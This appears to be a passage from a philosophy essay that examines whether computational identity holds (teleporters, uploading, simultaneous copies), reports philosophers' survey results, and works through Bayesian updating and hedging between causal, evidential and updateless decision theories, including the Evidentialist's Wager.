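1. The brain on the station is in the same state as your brain would have been if the machine had done nothing.
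2. Nothing outside a brain can alter its experiences except by altering the brain.
3. So whether *you* should expect those experiences doesn't depend on how the brain got there.
4. You rightly expect to have the experiences on the far side of an ordinary doorway.
5. So you should expect to have the experiences on the station.
6. A silicon brain that works in the same way would have the same experiences.
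7. So you should expect to have the experiences of your upload.

The first two lines of the argument are about the mind, specifically which experiences occur, and line 3 moves to identity, or whose experiences they are. Computationalism about mind is introduced only at line 6. Bensinger mostly takes it for granted. The forum member who selected his post for wider attention agreed that he should have flagged the assumption, but thought it was reasonable enough that he didn't need to defend it there.

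One reader rejected line 3 on the animalist view that you are a physical organism. The organism walks through a doorway in one piece, whereas the teleporter takes it apart and assembles a duplicate. In his post, Bensinger argues against this sort of view that if a special causal history could end your stream of consciousness without changing any brain state, then so could a purple hat appearing on Pluto. But the animalist says that history determines who is having the experience, not what the brain on the station experiences. History often matters in this way. A banknote could match a genuine one atom for atom and still be a forgery because of who printed it.

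Bensinger would answer that he is asking "What's the very next thing I'm going to see?", not what to call things. But everyone already agrees that somebody will see the space station. The only thing left to predict is whether that person will be the traveller, which is the original question about identity.

Bensinger thinks that the feeling of lasting through time is just each brain state having memories of earlier ones, along with much the same goals and personality. When a hungry man decides to make a sandwich, the brain that opens the fridge is slightly different from the one that made the plan, and the brain that tastes the sandwich is different again. If Bensinger is right, the person on the station has this feeling as much as anyone does.

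However, the later person's memories may not give the traveller a reason to look forward to being her. Sider (2018), in *Asymmetric personal identity*, imagines a bored suburban man, Daytime Mitty, whose body gets up every night and fights crime. Nighttime Mitty remembers the days, but Daytime Mitty never remembers the nights. Sider judges that Nighttime Mitty *was* Daytime Mitty, but that Daytime Mitty *will not be* Nighttime Mitty. Even if someone told Daytime Mitty the whole story, he would regard the crime-fighter as a lucky stranger living out his dream. Sider concludes that memory ties a later person to an earlier one only from the later person's point of view. The earlier person needs other ties, such as intentions she expects to carry out. The case shows that Bensinger needs a further premise to get from the later person's memories to the earlier person's expectations. It doesn't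 show that the traveller dies, since a traveller with plans for her week on the station has those other ties.

Bensinger also says that your fear of the teleporter isn't evidence that it would kill you, since you would feel it either way. He is right, but the same reasoning applies to the person who steps out at the other end, who would be sure that she had survived even if she were a new person.

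If two copies come out, Bensinger thinks that you should "anticipate having both experiences". He means that one future version of you will have one experience and another version will have the other, not that you will see two scenes at once. A reader gave the example of a student who will be copied next week and should revise for both physics and chemistry, because she will sit an exam in one while her copy sits an exam in the other. This is good advice, but it would be equally good if she thought of the copy as a sister and wanted her to pass.

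Another reader still wanted to know which of the two experiences would be his. Bensinger challenges such people to name the physical fact they are missing. They can't name one, but neither could Lewis's two gods, who knew every fact about their world and still didn't know which god they were. A copy who wakes with her eyes shut can likewise know every physical fact without knowing which copy she is.

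### What is left after rejecting souls

In much of his post, Bensinger argues against the idea of a ghost that sits inside the brain and watches its experiences. One participant in the 2024 discussion replied that refuting this does not make computationalism more probable, because computationalism is not the only alternative to souls. Experience could depend on the physical brain in a way that no computation captures, or we could be sceptics about consciousness or identity.

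The participant slightly overstated the point. Suppose you give 20% probability to souls, 30% to computational identity and 50% to other views. If you then rule out souls, computational identity rises to 37.5% and the other views to 62.5%. But the odds between them are still 3 to 5, and somebody who never believed in souls has no reason to change her mind.

The questioner who began the discussion went further and argued that computational identity fits badly with physicalism. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in a laptop running a Python program, the laptop does something the program doesn't specify. What happens depends on the hardware, and the program is a simplified description of what the hardware does. If we enlarged "the computation" to include cosmic rays and everything else that affects the result, it would include everything physically there, and scanning the connections between your neurons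 would no longer be enough to preserve you.

A defender replied that the laptop is still running the program until the ray strikes, and that categories can be useful even if they have borderline cases, as "human" does. Computationalism also doesn't imply that only the connections between neurons matter. If the brain's molecules turn out to be important, an emulation can include them. This shows that there may be a level of description between a crude one and a complete one, but not that a description at that level is what makes you the person you are. Two couples' marriages can have the same terms and still be different marriages.

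Another defender argued that the physical view is a special case of the computational one, because a powerful enough model of computation can describe anything physical. The critic replied that simulating something isn't the same as doing it, since flight simulators don't fly. The defender accepted that a theory this general predicts nothing by itself. If so, the theory alone can't establish whether the traveller will survive.

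### One computation and two people

Computational identity has most trouble with copies that exist at the same time. The participant who listed the alternatives to souls separated two questions: why you are the same person as you were last year, and why you are a different person from your identical twin. Treating a person as an abstract pattern helps answer the first question, because a pattern can survive the replacement of atoms, but it doesn't help answer the second, because computations are easy to copy. One defender pointed out that quantum states can't be copied perfectly, and that future technology may make physical states easy to copy too. But nearly everyone who holds the view has classical computation in mind, and two physical duplicates would still be two objects.

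Suppose that one copy, Anna, wakes in the red room with a headache and the other, Bella, wakes in the blue room without one. If Anna and Bella are both the same computation, then they are the same person. But Anna has a headache and Bella doesn't. Someone who thinks a person is a computation can avoid the contradiction by saying that one person has a headache in the red room and none in the blue room. Then the question "Do I have a headache?" has no answer until we add "here", so the computation alone doesn't determine the answer.

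In another thread, a participant was happy to say that there can be two of him, as there can be two rocks. But two similar rocks are two things of the same kind, and people who worry about copying usually want to know which of the things they are.

In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang poses a dilemma: if an upload isn't conscious, its survival is worthless to me, and if it is conscious, its consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me". Wang argues that consciousness depends on energy-consuming processes in a particular physical system, which can't be transferred by copying the system's structure. Someone who thinks a person is a computation will reject that premise. But showing that the upload is conscious isn't enough to answer Wang, because the second case already assumes it.

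### Parfit and what matters in survival

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that people who argue about such cases attach too much importance to identity. Suppose that surgeons divide a woman's brain and transplant each half into a new body, and that both patients wake with her memories and character. She can't be both of them, because they are two people. If only one half had survived, we would have said that she was that patient, and it seems odd that she could cease to exist because the other operation also succeeded. As Sider explains, Parfit's solution is that the original woman does cease to exist, but this isn't bad for her, because each patient preserves what was important to her about surviving.

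Parfit also describes a teleporter that scans a traveller without destroying him and builds a replica on Mars. The scanner damages the traveller's heart, and he learns that he will die in a few days. The replica will love the same people and finish the traveller's work. Parfit thinks the traveller's prospects are about as good as ordinary survival, even though most of us would be terrified in his place.

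If Parfit is right, a selfish person deciding whether to help her copy should ask whether her relation to it contains what she cares about in her own survival, not whether it *is* her. The disputed premise then becomes something like the equal-concern claim. Arguments that relied on identity to give a selfish person a motive, as in the two rooms, have to rely on this relation instead.

The relation may not give her the same motive. Before the copying, she has the same reason to care about each copy, because both will continue her memories and plans. Once they exist, neither copy continues the other. Anna won't remember what Bella does this afternoon or carry out the plans Bella makes at lunch. They are more like sisters who share a childhood. Parfit's view therefore supports paying before the copies wake, but gives the woman who already sees red much less reason to pay.

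### Hedden and the person at a moment

Brian Hedden removes personal identity from the theory of rationality. In *Time-slice rationality* (Hedden 2015), he argues that, for judging rationality, your relation to yourself at another time isn't importantly different from your relation to somebody else. In his view, the rules of rationality apply to a *time-slice*, a person at a moment. One of his motives is that puzzle cases make it hard to say who is the same person as whom.

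Hedden therefore rejects two popular principles. One specifies how your present beliefs should fit with your earlier ones, and the other requires you to defer to the beliefs you expect to have later. He replaces them with two others, that your beliefs should fit the evidence you have now and that you should defer to anyone you regard as an expert, which may include your future self.

The woman in the red room wanted to pay when her eyes were shut, and now she refuses. For Hedden, this conflict between her earlier and later wishes is no more irrational in itself than a conflict between two people. She also doesn't have to work out whether she is the same person as the one who wanted to pay. So rationality alone can't require her to be loyal to her past self, although she may happen to feel that loyalty.

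Hedden's thesis doesn't refute UDT. A defender could say that a person at a moment should follow the policy that is best according to some suitable prior, whether or not she ever held that prior. This rule is about what to do now, so it doesn't depend on who she was yesterday. The thesis also allows people's desires to involve identity. If a woman wants to be comfortable in old age, she needs some view about which old woman will be her, but a decision theory can take that view as given, as part of what she wants.

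### Which views leave the premise open

Computational identity remains possible on some of these views and not on others:

| View | Can whatever runs my computation be me? |
|---|---|
| Computationalism about mind | Yes, but the view doesn't imply it |
| Animalism | No, because I am one organism |
| Psychological continuity with a normal causal history | No, because some instances lack the history |
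| Psychological continuity with any cause | Not in general: I may survive uploading, but simultaneous copies are different people |
| Identity as a further fact beyond body and psychology | No, because the computation doesn't settle the further fact |
| No self | No, because there is nobody for it to be |
| Parfit on survival | Identity isn't what matters |
| Hedden on rationality | Possibly, but the rules of rational choice don't depend on it |

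The sceptical view that Madden discusses, that there is no self, also came up in the 2024 discussion. One participant thought it coherent to believe both that consciousness is computation and that personal identity is an illusion. Another replied that uploading would then trivially preserve identity, since there would be nothing to lose. That might reassure someone about to be uploaded, but it doesn't give a selfish woman a reason to count her copy's money as her own.

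### What philosophers believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey that ran from 15 October to 16 November 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed it. One question, as PhilPapers published it, was "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?" Of those who answered, 35.2% accepted or leaned towards survival, 40.1% chose death and 24.8% gave some other answer.

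The view that a person survives uploading was less popular. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* gives the wording "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Of those who responded, 27.5% chose survival, 54.2% chose death and 18.4% gave other answers. Only about 1,000 people answered, because the survey put this additional question to a random sixth of participants and to volunteers. They therefore differ somewhat from the group that answered the earlier question.

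In the first survey, in 2009, 36.2% chose survival in the teletransporter and 31.1% chose death, according to figures a reader quoted on the website Christ and Pop Culture. Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing the main results of the two surveys, because the later one covered many more departments and left out people who skipped a question or didn't know the issue. So we shouldn't infer that philosophers have turned against teleportation.

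The survey had no question that named computational identity, but support for it is probably lower than the 27.5% who think we would survive uploading. In the uploading question, an emulation *replaces* the brain, so someone who believes in psychological continuity can answer "survival" and still deny that two simultaneous copies are one person. The psychological view was the most popular account of personal identity in the survey, with 43.7%, compared with 19.1% for the biological view and 14.9% for a further fact.

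Many philosophers also seem to separate the question of whether a machine could be conscious from the question of whether a person could survive as one. In the survey, 39.2% accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious and 26.8% rejected this. But on uploading, about twice as many respondents chose death as chose survival, the answer that follows if a person is a computation. These results don't establish which view is right.

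## How far confidence should move

Suppose someone thought the writings about predictors depended on computational identity, and she now doubts computational identity. Once she puts numbers on her beliefs, she can use probability theory to work out how much less to believe the writings' conclusions. The numbers below are illustrations. Let A be a conclusion in decision theory, such as that you should take one box, and let C be computational identity. P(A) is her confidence in A, and P(A | C) is the confidence she would have in A if she were sure of C.

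### When other arguments remain

In *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, Eva and Hartmann (2018) treat hearing an argument as a kind of learning, in which you receive evidence for the premises. The argument is strong to the extent that this evidence also supports the conclusion. How much you should change your mind depends partly on what you already believed, so the same doubt about a premise can matter a lot to one reader and hardly at all to another who has different reasons for accepting the conclusion.

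Her confidence in A is an average over the two possibilities for C:

P(A) = P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C)

Suppose she lowers P(C) from 0.5 to 0.2 because of the objections to computational identity. If A is the claim that you should take one box when box B is opaque, the evidential argument and FDT's argument still support it if C is false. She might set P(A | C) at 0.75 and P(A | not C) at 0.70, so P(A) falls from 0.725 to 0.71. But if A is the claim that the purely selfish woman in the red room should pay, she has very little reason to believe it without C. If she sets the two conditional probabilities at 0.6 and 0.1, P(A) falls from 0.35 to 0.20.

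In general, if doubt about C leaves P(A | C) and P(A | not C) unchanged, P(A) falls by the gap between them multiplied by the fall in P(C). The gap is 0.05 for one-boxing and 0.5 for the red room, so the same fall in P(C) lowers P(A) ten times as much in the red room. P(A) never falls by more than P(C) does.

An independent argument makes this gap smaller. Suppose an argument from C has a 60% chance of establishing A if C is true, and no chance if C is false. A second argument, which doesn't rely on C, has a 50% chance of establishing A. If neither argument works, A still has a 10% chance of being true.

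| Arguments available | P(A) if C is true | P(A) if C is false | P(A) when P(C) is 0.5 | P(A) when P(C) is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the argument from C | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Both arguments | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The second argument has an even chance of working, so it halves the gap from 0.54 to 0.27. If the chance were 90%, it would remove nine tenths of the gap.

This calculation assumes that the two arguments succeed or fail independently. But FDT's argument for one-boxing and the argument from computational identity both rely on the shared-output claim, so someone who starts to doubt that claim has to lower her confidence in both. The evidential argument doesn't rely on that claim, so it is a better backup for her conclusion.

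A bad argument for a claim isn't normally evidence against it. It can be weak evidence against the claim if the claim's best defenders offer nothing else, since they would probably have used a better argument if they had one. It can also reduce our trust in the people who gave it. Finding that defenders of one-boxing rely on a doubtful premise gives a reader reason to reconsider if she accepted one-boxing mainly because she admired them, but not if she worked out the expected payoffs herself.

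### When the conclusion requires the premise

Now suppose you discover that A *requires* C, in the strong sense that A can't be true unless C is. You started with P(A) = 0.7 and P(C) = 0.5, and regarded the two as independent. The discovery rules out "A and not C", so you strike out that possibility and scale up the others until they add up to 1 again:

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
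| A and C | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| A and not C | 0.35 | 0 |
| C and not A | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.23 |

P(A) falls from 0.7 to about 0.54, and P(C) rises from 0.5 to about 0.77. Your confidence in C rises because you had reasons to believe A that didn't depend on C, and you now know that if A is true, so is C.

Both people in the 2024 exchange can therefore be partly right. If the decision theory did require computational identity, the questioner should have had less confidence in the theory, and the commenter could still have treated it as evidence for computational identity.

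How far each belief moves depends on where it started. The rise in P(C) and the fall in P(A) are in the same ratio as the original values of P(C) and P(not A). In the example this ratio is 0.5 to 0.3, so C gains more than A loses. Other starting points give different results:

| P(A) before | P(C) before | P(A) after | P(C) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
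| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

A reader who is nearly sure of A should mostly conclude that computational identity is true. A reader who began with serious doubts about computational identity should lose more than half of her confidence in A.

Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad show in *Learning From Conditionals* (2019) that this pattern is general. If someone considers every combination of A and B possible, and then learns for certain that A guarantees B, they become less confident in A and more confident in B. Some philosophers find it implausible that learning "if A, then B" should always count against A. Eva and colleagues reply that the new information rules out some of the ways A could have been true, so A has become a riskier claim.

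Eva and colleagues also discuss an apparent counterexample. Harry thinks his friend Sue probably failed an exam. He sees her buying a ski outfit, and then someone tells him that if she passed, her father will take her skiing. Harry sensibly becomes *more* confident that she passed. Eva and colleagues answer that Harry has learned two things, and that the outfit raises his confidence because he thought Sue was unlikely to buy one if she had failed. Likewise, a reader of an essay on decision theory may learn that A requires C and find a new argument for C a page later, and she has to take account of both.

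### What the calculation assumes

The figures 0.54 and 0.77 depend on A and C being independent at the start. Someone might instead believe A almost entirely because she believes C, with P(A | C) = 0.8 and P(A | not C) = 0.1. If P(C) is 0.5, then P(A) is 0.45, and "A and not C" has a probability of 0.05. When she rules out that combination, P(A) falls to 0.42 and P(C) rises to 0.53. She learns little because she already thought A was unlikely without C. She also can't use A as significant support for C, since she would be counting the same reasons twice. If she had believed A *only* because of C, with P(A | not C) at zero, the discovery would change neither probability.

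The calculation has a further problem for someone who did have independent reasons for A. If A really requires C, any argument that seemed to establish A without C must contain a mistake. Yet the calculation leaves the odds of A given C at 7 to 3, as if those arguments were still as good as before. Suppose the reader finds the mistake and first lowers P(A) to 0.5. Striking out "A and not C" then leaves P(A) at one third and P(C) at two thirds. Both are lower than in the original calculation, because weaker independent support for A also means weaker support for C.

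It may also seem odd to assign probabilities to this sort of discovery, because the usual theory of rational belief demands certainty about every logical truth. If A logically requires C, a perfectly rational person would have given "A and not C" a probability of zero from the beginning. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) relaxes this demand by developing an idea of the philosopher Ian Hacking. A situation counts as possible for you until your experience or reasoning has ruled it out, even if it is logically impossible. Learning a logical fact then rules out some of these situations. Someone who plans to respond in any way other than by scaling up her confidence in the remaining situations would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose her money.

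Pettigrew cautions that "A entails C" is a stronger statement than "it isn't the case that A is true and C false". A physicist might already be certain that Mercury's orbit shifts in a particular way, and then discover that Einstein's equations entail the shift. She already gave "the equations are true and there is no shift" a probability of zero, so striking it out changes nothing. But the discovery could reasonably make her more confident in the equations. To represent this, we have to include the entailment itself among the things she had an opinion about.

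The same precaution is needed when the discovery is tentative. In the original example, the statement "A and not-C are not both true" already had a probability of 0.65. If you become 50% confident that A requires C and therefore lower that probability to 0.5, P(A) rises from 0.7 to 0.77, even though you have just found a possible weakness in the case for A.

Eva and Hartmann describe a similar mistake. You know that gold is in exactly one of four regions of a country, and you think each is equally likely. Someone tells you that if the gold is in the west, there is a 50% chance that it is in the south-west. You already believed this, so nothing should change. But the statement "the gold is in the south-west or not in the west" is false only if the gold is in the north-west, so its probability is 0.75. If you lower that to 0.5, you double the probability of the north-west for no reason.

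A better approach is to treat "A requires C" as a separate claim and average over whether it is true. If you are 50% confident in that claim, P(A) is about 0.62, halfway between 0.54 and 0.7, and P(C) is about 0.63.

### Acting while unsure

Degrees of belief don't by themselves determine what to do. A person who thinks the updateless verdict on counterfactual mugging is probably wrong may still have reason to pay. Let r be her credence in that verdict. If it is right, paying is better than refusing by $4,950, the value of the policy before the toss. If it is wrong, paying simply wastes $100. If she weights each result by her credence, she should pay when:

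r × $4,950 > (1 − r) × $100

This is true whenever r is above about 2%. She should still pay if the dispute about computational identity reduces her confidence from 0.7 to 0.54, or even to 0.08.

This way of choosing comes from work on uncertainty between decision theories, including MacAskill's *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (2016). For each act, you multiply its value according to each theory by your credence in that theory, then add up the results. MacAskill calls the total the act's *meta expected value*. He thinks people implicitly hedge in this way, and that this explains why their judgements seem to favour CDT in some cases and EDT in others.

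MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues illustrate this in *The Evidentialist's Wager* with two versions of Newcomb's problem. In the first, the opaque box may hold a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Most people feel it would be crazy to risk the cure for the gum, so they take one box. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box may hold another million doses plus the gum. Now it seems crazy to leave a million certain doses behind. CDT recommends taking two boxes both times and EDT recommends taking one, so neither theory fits both judgements. Hedging between them does, because in the first version the choice affects a million lives under EDT but only a stick of gum under CDT, and in the second version these stakes are reversed.

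They also imagine a book from the distant future that gives a completely convincing account of the correct decision theory. The book costs $5, and many lives depend on your choice. Not buying it would seem reckless. But if you ought simply to do what the correct theory recommends, buying the book is a mistake, since both CDT and EDT imply that you would do better to make the right choice immediately and keep the $5. Buying it makes sense only if there is something you ought to do given your uncertainty about the theories.

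If people do hedge, the intuition that you should take one box is weak evidence for EDT. In the standard problem, one-boxing comes out ahead by $979,000 under EDT and two-boxing by $1,000 under CDT, so a credence of about 0.1% in EDT is enough to favour one-boxing. Someone could therefore have a strong intuition in favour of one-boxing while hardly believing EDT.

Hedging doesn't always favour updateless theories. Here are the credences at which it recommends the updateless act in four problems, if we value burning to death at a loss of $10 million:

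| Problem | Updateless act | Gain if the updateless verdict is right | Loss if it is wrong | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes | Take one box | $979,010 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | $4,950 | $100 | 2% |
| Instant blackmail | Refuse | $89 | $900 | 91% |
| Bomb | Take Left | $100 | $9,999,900 | 99.999% |

Someone who is 60% confident in all four verdicts should therefore pay the mugger, pay the blackmailer and stay away from the bomb.

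The theory of identity could occasionally change what she does. Suppose she is 95% confident in refusing the blackmailer and 50% confident in computational identity. If she found that refusing required computational identity, she would rule out "A and not C", and her confidence in refusing would fall to about 90.5%. That would be just below the threshold, so she should then pay.

### The Evidentialist's Wager

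MacAskill and colleagues use hedging to argue that an altruist should usually follow EDT even if she is far more confident in CDT. Their main example is a Newcomb problem in which box A holds one dose of a cure, which will save one life, and box B holds either ten doses or none. The predictor is right 99% of the time. Taking both boxes saves one more life according to CDT, while taking only box B saves 8.8 more lives on average according to EDT.

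A person with only 1% credence in EDT would still take both boxes, because 0.01 × 8.8 is much less than 0.99 × 1. The stakes for EDT would have to be 11.25 times higher to change her choice. The next step in the argument is that they probably are that high, because she isn't the only one choosing:

1. There will probably be a vast number of people, some of whom think as she does and face similar problems.
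2. If she takes one box, this is evidence that they will too, and so that many more people will receive the cure.
3. EDT counts this evidence in favour of one-boxing. CDT doesn't, because her choice has no effect on theirs.
4. So the existence of these people raises the stakes for EDT and leaves the stakes for CDT unchanged.
5. When one theory has much higher stakes and you give it some credence, you should act on it.
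6. So she should take one box.

The resemblance can be slight. If her one-boxing makes each of the others one percentage point more likely to take one box, 1,025 of them are enough. MacAskill and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives. They say the same argument works for FDT.

The wager does not depend on the view that a person is a computation. The other people can be strangers with different bodies, memories and characters, as long as they approach these problems in a similar way. But the wager does assume altruism, because a selfish person gains nothing when strangers receive a cure. It could still sway her if she thought that exact copies of her on distant planets *were* her and counted their gains as her own.

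Reasoning similar to the wager's can lead an altruist who follows EDT to pay in counterfactual mugging after she has seen tails, even though the wager isn't an argument for updateless theories. Omega may be making the same offer to other people elsewhere, and about half of their coins will land heads. If her paying makes each of them one percentage point more likely to be someone who pays, her decision to pay is worth an average of $49.50 per person. Three such people outweigh her $100 if she cares about their money as much as her own. She pays for the sake of people who exist, so she doesn't need to give any weight to the heads result that she knows didn't happen to her.

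One objection to the wager is that some people may tend to do the opposite of whatever you do. If there are as many of them as there are people who choose as you do, the effects cancel out. MacAskill and colleagues answer that you have no reason to think you are so unusual, and that an exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence. If people who choose the opposite were in the majority, EDT would itself recommend taking two boxes, and the stakes for EDT would still be higher.

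### Can we compare the stakes?

Hedging makes sense only if a dollar or a life counts for the same amount under each theory. This condition is notoriously hard to meet in ethics. Someone torn between maximising welfare and obeying strict moral rules has no obvious way to say how many lives would outweigh one broken rule. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is much easier for decision theories. CDT and EDT both take your values as given and differ only in which probabilities they use, so we can apply one scale of value to both.

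A critic could say that this scale is biased in EDT's favour, but "The Evidentialist's Wager" gives a case where a correlation lowers the stakes for EDT. You can win money for a good charity, with $10,000 in box A and possibly $20,000 in box B. Your evil twin always chooses as you do, plays for half as much, and gives his winnings to a cause that does as much harm as the charity does good. For CDT the stakes are $10,000 with or without the twin. For EDT they are $4,800, half of what they would be without him. Such a reduction becomes less likely when there are very many correlated people.

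This defence is reasonable for CDT and EDT but harder to extend to updateless theories. The $4,950 in counterfactual mugging is an average over both results of the toss, whereas the $100 is a loss given that the coin landed tails. We could instead measure the loss from before the toss, when it had only a 50% chance of occurring, so that it would count as $50 and the credence needed to justify paying would fall from 2% to 1%. An agent who updates ranks her acts the same way on either measure, so her theory doesn't determine which one is correct.

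A factor of two hardly matters in counterfactual mugging, but in Bomb the choice of measure changes the recommendation. A person who would take Left sees a bomb only about once in a trillion trillion times. If we multiply the $10 million loss by that probability, the result is almost zero, and even a tiny credence in the updateless verdict is enough reason to take Left. If we measure the loss for someone already looking at the bomb, she needs to be 99.999% confident in that verdict to take Left. Putting money and lives on a single scale doesn't settle this, because the disagreement is over which beliefs to use when adding up the values.

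### Small credences and enormous stakes

Even if stakes can be compared across theories, a theory that hardly anyone believes could determine our choices. If Omega's prize were $1 billion instead of $10,000, a credence of one in five million in the updateless verdict would justify paying the $100. Someone who wanted your $100 would only need to describe a big enough prize and convince you that Omega would pay it.

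The wager has the same feature in an infinite universe. If infinitely many people choose as you do, the stakes for EDT grow without limit as we count larger regions of space, while those for CDT stay the same. MacAskill and colleagues show that, on one way of comparing infinite worlds, *any* credence in EDT above zero is enough to justify one-boxing. They admit that this method has serious drawbacks. For example, it can rank one world above another that contains exactly the same people with the same welfare, just because the people are in different places. The known ways of avoiding this leave many infinite worlds impossible to compare.

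Some readers will take this as a reason not to hedge at all. They could act on whichever decision theory they find most probable, a rule philosophers call *My Favourite Theory*. This prevents tiny credences from determining the choice, but it also means someone who is 51% confident in CDT should give up a very likely million doses of the cure to get a stick of gum. A compromise would be to hedge only among theories with a reasonable chance of being true. That would require a cut-off, and if it were 5%, someone with 3% credence in the updateless verdict would go from paying the mugger to refusing.

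She may also be unsure whether to hedge or to follow her favourite theory. She needs a further rule to deal with that uncertainty, and she may be unsure about that rule too. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution. They consider it an open question whether we ought to hedge between decision theories, and defend only the claim that if we ought to, an altruist should generally do what EDT recommends.
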